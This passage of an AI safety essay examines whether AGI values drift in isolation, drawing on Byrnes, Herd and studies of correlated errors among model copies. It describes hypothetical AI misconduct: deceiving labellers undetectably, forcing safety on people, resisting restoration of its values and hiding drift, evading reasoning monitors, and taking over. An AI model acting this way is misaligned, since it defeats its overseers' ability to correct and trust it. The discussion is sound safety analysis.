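Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, discusses the first premise in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). He writes about brain-like AGI, a hypothetical system that would learn continually and get its motives from a built-in reward function, as he thinks the human brain does. Programmers could write any reward function they liked. Byrnes imagines that a research group has already built such a system, which lies and cheats without caring about anyone, and asks him what reward function to write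 instead.

Byrnes starts from two human drives. *Sympathy Reward* makes a person feel good when she thinks a friend is happy, and bad when she thinks the friend is suffering. *Approval Reward* is the same response when the friend is thinking about her, so she wants friends and people she admires to think well of her. In time she can enjoy their approval by imagining it, and this develops into pride and a self-image. Byrnes thinks an AGI with sympathy alone might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Approval Reward works against this because it leads people to respect one another's wishes and to take pride in following social norms.

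If decency depends on approval, it might not last when there is nobody to approve. Byrnes explores this worry in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist notes that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, Byrnes pictures himself being caught and feeling ashamed. The pessimist argues that this would not restrain a very powerful AGI, which could think of lies that nobody would ever detect. He accepts that pride may be enough for a while, but thinks pride eventually needs real experiences of winning approval and getting caught. He says people "go off the rails in the absence of social contact", and also when they have unchecked power over others.

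The post gives no evidence for the claim about isolation. The human groups in the earlier sections are not good evidence for it either, because their members had plenty of social contact, nearly all of it with one another. These groups support only the narrower claim that people can change when nobody independent is around to correct them. Jones and Asahara are better examples of the pessimist's other claim, about power.

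The optimist replies that Lee Kuan Yew held great power in Singapore for thirty years and stayed fairly sane and humble. People can also care how they would look to a cartoon character, who can neither catch them nor be tricked into admiring them. Even if people do need occasional contact, researchers could find out why. The cause might be an adjustable setting, which programmers could set differently in an AGI. The pessimist doubts this, and the two drop the subject.

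Byrnes tentatively thinks that pride in one's virtues can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if it develops in the right way. He notices that he worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person would not mind. But he is hardly bothered when people think less of him for disagreeing with them, as long as he is confident he is right. He concludes that he cares more about being honest and correct than about being liked.

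Byrnes suggests two ways such pride can develop, using the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. On what Byrnes calls the "person-first" pathway, Bob takes up wine because people he admires are keen on it. On the "desire-first" pathway, Bob loves the taste of wine, comes to admire others who share his enthusiasm, and then feels proud of being like them. An AGI that learned honesty the person-first way might learn only to seem honest, since that is enough to win approval. Byrnes would rather give it a strong dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding, and hope it comes to take pride in telling the truth. He thinks his own honesty developed this way.

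This answers the worry about power better than the worry about isolation. An AGI that loved understanding might keep seeking the truth however long it was alone, but it would not necessarily keep caring about people. That is partly why Byrnes wants it to keep receiving some real human approval.

### Two dilemmas about changing an AGI's values

The pessimist believes the need for contact has a deep cause, which Byrnes calls the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". Suppose a system labels an AGI's statements as honest or dishonest, and the AGI gradually develops gut reactions that match the labels. The developers can either keep supplying labels or stop at some point.

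If the developers continue labelling, the labels will eventually stop matching what they meant. This is Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes unreliable once someone is trying to score well on it. For instance, the AGI might find a way to mislead people that the labellers could not detect. The labellers would mark the results as honest, and the AGI would learn to feel good about deceiving them. If the developers stop, the AGI will keep learning about the world while its reactions stay the same, until those reactions no longer mean what they used to. An AGI whose reactions came from ordinary conversations might feel nothing when it altered a memory it shared with a thousand copies, though this could be a serious kind of lie.

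The "value drift dilemma" is whether to lock in some of an AGI's values, such as the belief that torture is bad. If none are locked in, nobody can predict what the AGI will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. But locking them in prevents the AGI from improving morally. For example, a machine locked to respectable European opinion in 1700 might still defend slavery today. Fixed values may also fail badly in circumstances that nobody foresaw.

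Byrnes finds both options in each dilemma unacceptable, but he notes that humanity would face the same choices if AGI were impossible. If he has to choose, he mostly prefers to keep updating the AGI's reactions and leave its values unlocked, as human societies do, and to rely on the AGI's foresight to preserve what it cares about. His favourite plan would also postpone part of the problem. The AGI would read everything people have written, work out how to protect the world from dangerous AI, and discuss its ideas with people before anyone deployed strange new technology. He calls this the best of a bad set of plans and expects it to fail.

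Isolation would partly take this choice away from the developers, because an AGI that hears from nobody receives no new labels. Its reactions might stay fixed while its ideas changed. Or it might keep adjusting its reactions to please imagined people, and nobody would correct it when it imagined them wrongly.

An AGI could become isolated even if its developers talked to it often. Byrnes suggests it might think 100 times as fast as a person. At that speed, it would do 100 days' worth of human thinking between daily meetings with its developers, and nearly two years' worth between weekly ones.

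### Reasoning beyond the training examples

Byrnes thinks that an AGI could radically change its picture of the world through philosophical reasoning alone, which supports the third premise. Seth Herd makes a related argument about language models in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025). He imagines "SuperClaude", a helpful and honest agent with a modest long-term memory. A user asks it to evaluate a product, and it begins by sorting real reviews from fake ones. When it finishes, it asks itself why it was doing this and remembers that it wanted to judge the product. It may then ask why it wanted to do that.

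Usually the AGI will just give the user the results. But its training has taught it to check that each task serves some larger goal, and it may eventually check the user's request the same way. It might conclude that its deepest goal is to follow instructions, which would be harmless. It might also decide that being harmless means forcing people to stay safe, which would be application capture without a leader.

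An agent reasoning about its goals may have to imagine situations far from its training, such as being in charge of the world. People seldom need to ask what they would do in that position, but a very capable agent might. Developers can train and test it on such questions, but Herd doubts that they could cover all the lines of reasoning it might follow. As of September 2025, he had found no experiment that directly tested what happens when a model reasons at length about its goals. His evidence was mostly anecdotal, such as reports that GPT-4o sometimes claimed in long conversations that it was conscious and wanted to survive.

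*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) found little value drift in simulated societies. It gave language models personas with values taken from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and had them hold a series of conversations. By the stricter of two measures, the values of 1.9% of personas changed when GPT-4o played them, and 6.4% when a small model, Gemma-4-E4B, did. This is some evidence against the idea that talking inevitably changes an agent's values. But the models were playing characters with assigned values, and the study does not claim to match how people's values change over time. Keeping a character consistent is also easier than keeping one's own values through years of original thought.

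In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that a language model acts as it does almost entirely because a person in similar circumstances would, whereas a brain-like AGI would act because the action was part of its own plan. If he is right, an isolated language model still has human habits to guide it. But those habits may help less in situations that no person has ever been in, such as a million-word conversation with one's own copies.

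### What a thousand agreeing copies are worth

An AGI could ask its copies to check its reasoning, but their agreement may add very little. Suppose that n judges each estimate some quantity. Their errors average zero, all have the same variance σ², and any two of them have a correlation of r. The variance of the judges' average error is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

If m judges made completely independent errors, the variance of their average would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the group is worth:

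m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

When r is 0, every judge counts in full. When r is 1, as with Guru Jane's followers, any number of judges counts as one. A thousand copies whose errors correlate at 0.9 count as

1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.9) = 1,000 / 900.1,

or about 1.1. Twelve people whose errors correlate at 0.3 count as 12/4.3, or about 2.8. Adding more judges soon stops helping, because m can never exceed 1/r. Even a million copies at 0.9 would still count as about 1.1.

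One independent person, as accurate as each of the thousand copies, would add nearly as much evidence as all of them together, but if she disagreed with them, she would lose a majority vote by a thousand to one.

The correlation of 0.9 is close to the one Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They asked 15 models to estimate quantities that are hard to look up, and collected about 2.5 million answers. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 answers from one model counted as only 1.1 independent answers. Combining 30 answers typically gave an error only 1.7% smaller than that of a single answer.

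The researchers then had the copies debate for three rounds. The spread of their answers shrank by 93%, but the error they shared stayed almost the same. Copies that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's did at least as well. Anyone who watched the debate might have taken the growing agreement as a sign that the copies were getting closer to the truth.

Reasoning can make a model's wrong answers more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same models with their reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to be identical when reasoning was on. An AGI that thought longer about a question might therefore get more agreement from its copies even when it was wrong.

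Using different models helps, but less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families whether one sentence followed from another, and found that they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on choosing the better of two answers. These models were more accurate than smaller ones, but their mistakes overlapped more.

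| Judges | Average correlation of errors | Independent judges they count as |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 copies (illustration) | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 30 answers from one small model (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.906 | 1.1 |
| 3 leading models from different companies (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 9 models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 versions of an AI judge (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
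| 12 people (illustration) | 0.3 | 2.8 |

People's judgments may be less correlated than the table assumes. Kohli estimates that ten human judges counted as between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on similar questions, which implies correlations of only about 0.08 to 0.16. The comparison favours people somewhat, because the correct answer was whatever most of the human judges had chosen. The estimate also treats people as strangers answering separately, whereas the answers of twelve Aum members would have been much more correlated on any question Asahara had settled.

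These studies measure mistakes on questions with an accepted answer, which is a different problem from drifting values. Copies are poor at finding an error that training gave them all, but they could be much better at noticing a change in only one of them. If an AGI has reasoned its way to a strange conclusion over several months, a fresh copy still has the original values and may object. The fourth premise is therefore strong for errors that were present from the start or that all the copies acquired together, but weak for drift in one copy, as long as the AGI consults copies that have not followed the same reasoning.

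### Reasons to expect the values to last

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that an intelligent agent has good reason to protect its goals. If it wants to cure diseases, a future version that wants something else will cure fewer of them, so the agent will try to prevent the change. Herd expects something similar in an agent with several open-ended goals once it realises that one of them could crowd out the rest, and he compares this to a liquid turning solid. When he tested Claude Opus 4.1, it came up with the idea of stopping its future self from reinterpreting its goals.

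But an agent can protect its goals only from changes it recognises. Lalich could have guarded her aim of social justice without noticing that her party was redefining it. Herd once hoped that an early AGI would preserve the good goals it started with. He now thinks this unlikely by default, because an agent about to fix its goals permanently has good reason to examine them first, and may reinterpret them when it does. If its values drift before it fixes them, it will protect the wrong ones and resist anyone who tries to restore the originals.

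Brain-like AGI would have clearer desires to protect, but its reward function would keep shaping them. Byrnes imagines one that wants everyone to feel bliss and also wants to respect social norms. He has a pessimist and an optimist debate what it would do. The pessimist fears that it would gradually shift the norms until they permitted giving people heroin. The optimist replies that it would notice what it was doing and disapprove. Human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single AGI could plan ahead. Byrnes now thinks the right balance between the two desires could prevent the gradual shift in norms, though he doesn't know what that balance is.

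A language model's goals are harder to find because they are mostly habits that training left in its weights. It may therefore have less reason to defend any particular goal and be less able to tell when one has changed.

An isolated AGI also has no leader like Asahara. In most of the human cases, a leader worked hard to change the members' values and gained money, obedience or sex from the change. Nobody would do this to an isolated AGI, punish its doubts or expel copies that disagreed. Leverage and the blissful conversations between copies of Claude show that drift doesn't need a leader, but without one there is less reason to expect the drift to continue in the same harmful direction. This objection therefore considerably weakens the comparison with cults.

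A brain-like AGI's own rewards might help change its values, as a leader does in a cult. Byrnes observes that people constantly decide, without realising it, whether to empathise with someone or shut them out, and tend to do whichever feels better. Because sympathy for people who are suffering is unpleasant, an AGI with this drive could make itself feel better by coming to see some of them as not really people. It would gain from the change much as Jones gained from his followers' devotion. A language model with fixed weights receives no rewards while it is working, but it can still learn bad habits during training if its developers reward them by mistake.

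Hermits and solitary scholars are the best human evidence against the first premise. Many hermits have lived alone for decades and kept their faith. The mathematician Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years, mostly in secret, and wanted to prove it as much at the end as at the beginning. But he found a serious gap in the proof he announced in 1993 only when another mathematician's questions led him to it, and repairing it took about another year and a former student's help. This suggests that he needed outside contact more to correct his reasoning than to keep his aim.

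Hermits, however, choose their life, and those who lose their faith may go home without leaving a record. Hermits also spent years among other people first, and many believe that God is watching. Byrnes's optimist would see this belief as imagined approval substituting for real approval. A proper test of the premise would measure people's values before and after long periods alone, and include the people who gave up.

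A brain-like AGI might resemble a hermit if its developers gave it human social drives and a long upbringing among people. If it thought 100 times as fast as a person, a year alone would give it a century of thinking, longer than any hermit has had. A language model is trained on more human writing than any scholar has read, which may keep it closer to ordinary human values, but that writing also includes a great deal about machines that turn against people.

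The last objection is that developers can restart a model whose weights are fixed. Restarting works well against drift that exists only in the context, and would have worked for the copies of Claude exchanging emoji. It is less effective when agents keep notes. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents biased memories, neutral memories or none, then checked the settings they chose when using software tools. Biased memories changed the choices of every model tested, while neutral ones had little effect. *Agent Drift* (2026) argues that agents reading one another's output in a shared memory in effect modify themselves, even though their weights never change.

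Developers can erase the memory as well, but they lose anything useful the agent has learned, so they will be reluctant to do it often. Restarting also does not remove tendencies that came from training, which may be why OpenAI's agents built a new message board after the company wiped the old one.

This objection is much weaker for brain-like AGI, because continual learning would change the system itself. Developers could save a version every month and restore an old one, but that would erase everything the AGI had learned since. They would also have to realise that something was wrong, and an AGI that protects its present goals, as Omohundro expects, would have a reason to hide it. Developers could therefore rely less on restarting an AGI whose values had changed if it was good at protecting them.

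These objections weaken the argument more for today's language models than for brain-like AGI. But the evidence doesn't show that even a brain-like AGI would *probably* lose its values, because nobody knows whether the first premise is true of people, let alone of a machine that nobody has built. The argument is still a good reason for developers not to assume that an AGI's values would survive long isolation.

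### Remedies and what they presuppose

If Byrnes's optimist is right that a need for contact comes from some adjustable mechanism, the most direct remedy would be to build an AGI without that mechanism. Researchers would first have to identify it in people and then reproduce the rest of human social motivation in software, which Byrnes calls an unsolved problem. Leaving the mechanism out may also be undesirable, because an AGI that didn't need others to keep its values steady might be less inclined to listen to them when its values were wrong.

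Other remedies would put people or other AI systems in regular contact with the AGI. An independent critic could look for errors that the AGI's copies would miss. The critic would have to be able to follow the AGI's reasoning without depending on it for money, information or explanations, and the AGI would have to take criticism seriously. A system that is usually right may learn that people who disagree with it are usually wrong, and then dismiss them when they are right. A very capable AGI could therefore find a reason to distrust outsiders in its own record, whereas Nguyen's cult leader had to invent one.

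An AGI could also influence its critics. Byrnes considers the possibility that a truth-seeking AGI would be superhumanly persuasive, and calls this a "double-edged sword". A critic who spent months talking with one might come to share its views, and would then be little more useful as a critic than another copy of the AGI. Changing critics regularly would help, provided that new ones formed an opinion before hearing the old ones' views.

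Models from different developers are cheaper than human critics and can keep up with an AGI's speed. They are useful to the extent that their errors differ, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more among accurate models and among those from the same developer. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the group became equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. On a set of comparisons drawn from safety data, a majority vote of the mixed group was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the six leading models alone.

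When models disagree, someone must still decide which one to believe. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, fewer than the best single model (90.5%). Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of questions with trusted answers to find which mistakes the models share. For questions about values, people would first have to agree on at least some of the answers.

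Disagreement between models may be more useful as a warning than agreement is as reassurance. In Kohli's study, the majority was right 90.9% of the time when all nine models agreed, but only 63.1% of the time when any dissented. Developers could have people review every case in which a model from another company, or a saved copy of the original AGI, objected to the AGI's proposal. The saved copy would be best at detecting drift, and the other company's model at finding mistakes that were there from the start, though neither would help with an error they both shared.

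Human review has to be frequent relative to how fast the AGI thinks. A hundred copies thinking at 100 times human speed would produce 10,000 days' worth of human thought every day. People could read only a tiny part of this, and if the AGI chose which part, they would be like a recruit who hears only favourable reports. They would do better to choose at random, and to read the AGI's private reasoning as well as its summaries. Herd thinks that monitoring a model's written reasoning will probably help, but is unlikely to permanently stop it from reconsidering its goals. Monitoring also works only if the AGI writes down what it is really thinking, in language that people can understand.

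Review can itself do harm if the AGI comes to value the reviewers' approval above everything else. Byrnes thinks an AGI that only wanted to please people in the short term would tell them what they wanted to hear, and that one that only wanted to please them in the long term might take over the world and brainwash them. Reviewers therefore need ways of checking the AGI's work that don't depend on how good it sounds. They also need the authority to stop the AGI and the willingness to do so.

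Even attentive reviewers may not know which changes to reverse. Suppose an AGI starts out with ordinary views about food and concludes, after the equivalent of fifty years' thought, that people should stop eating meat. Reviewers could treat this as drift and restore an earlier version, but they might be discarding a moral discovery. If they keep the change, they need a reason, independent of the AGI and its copies, to trust the AGI's judgment over their own.
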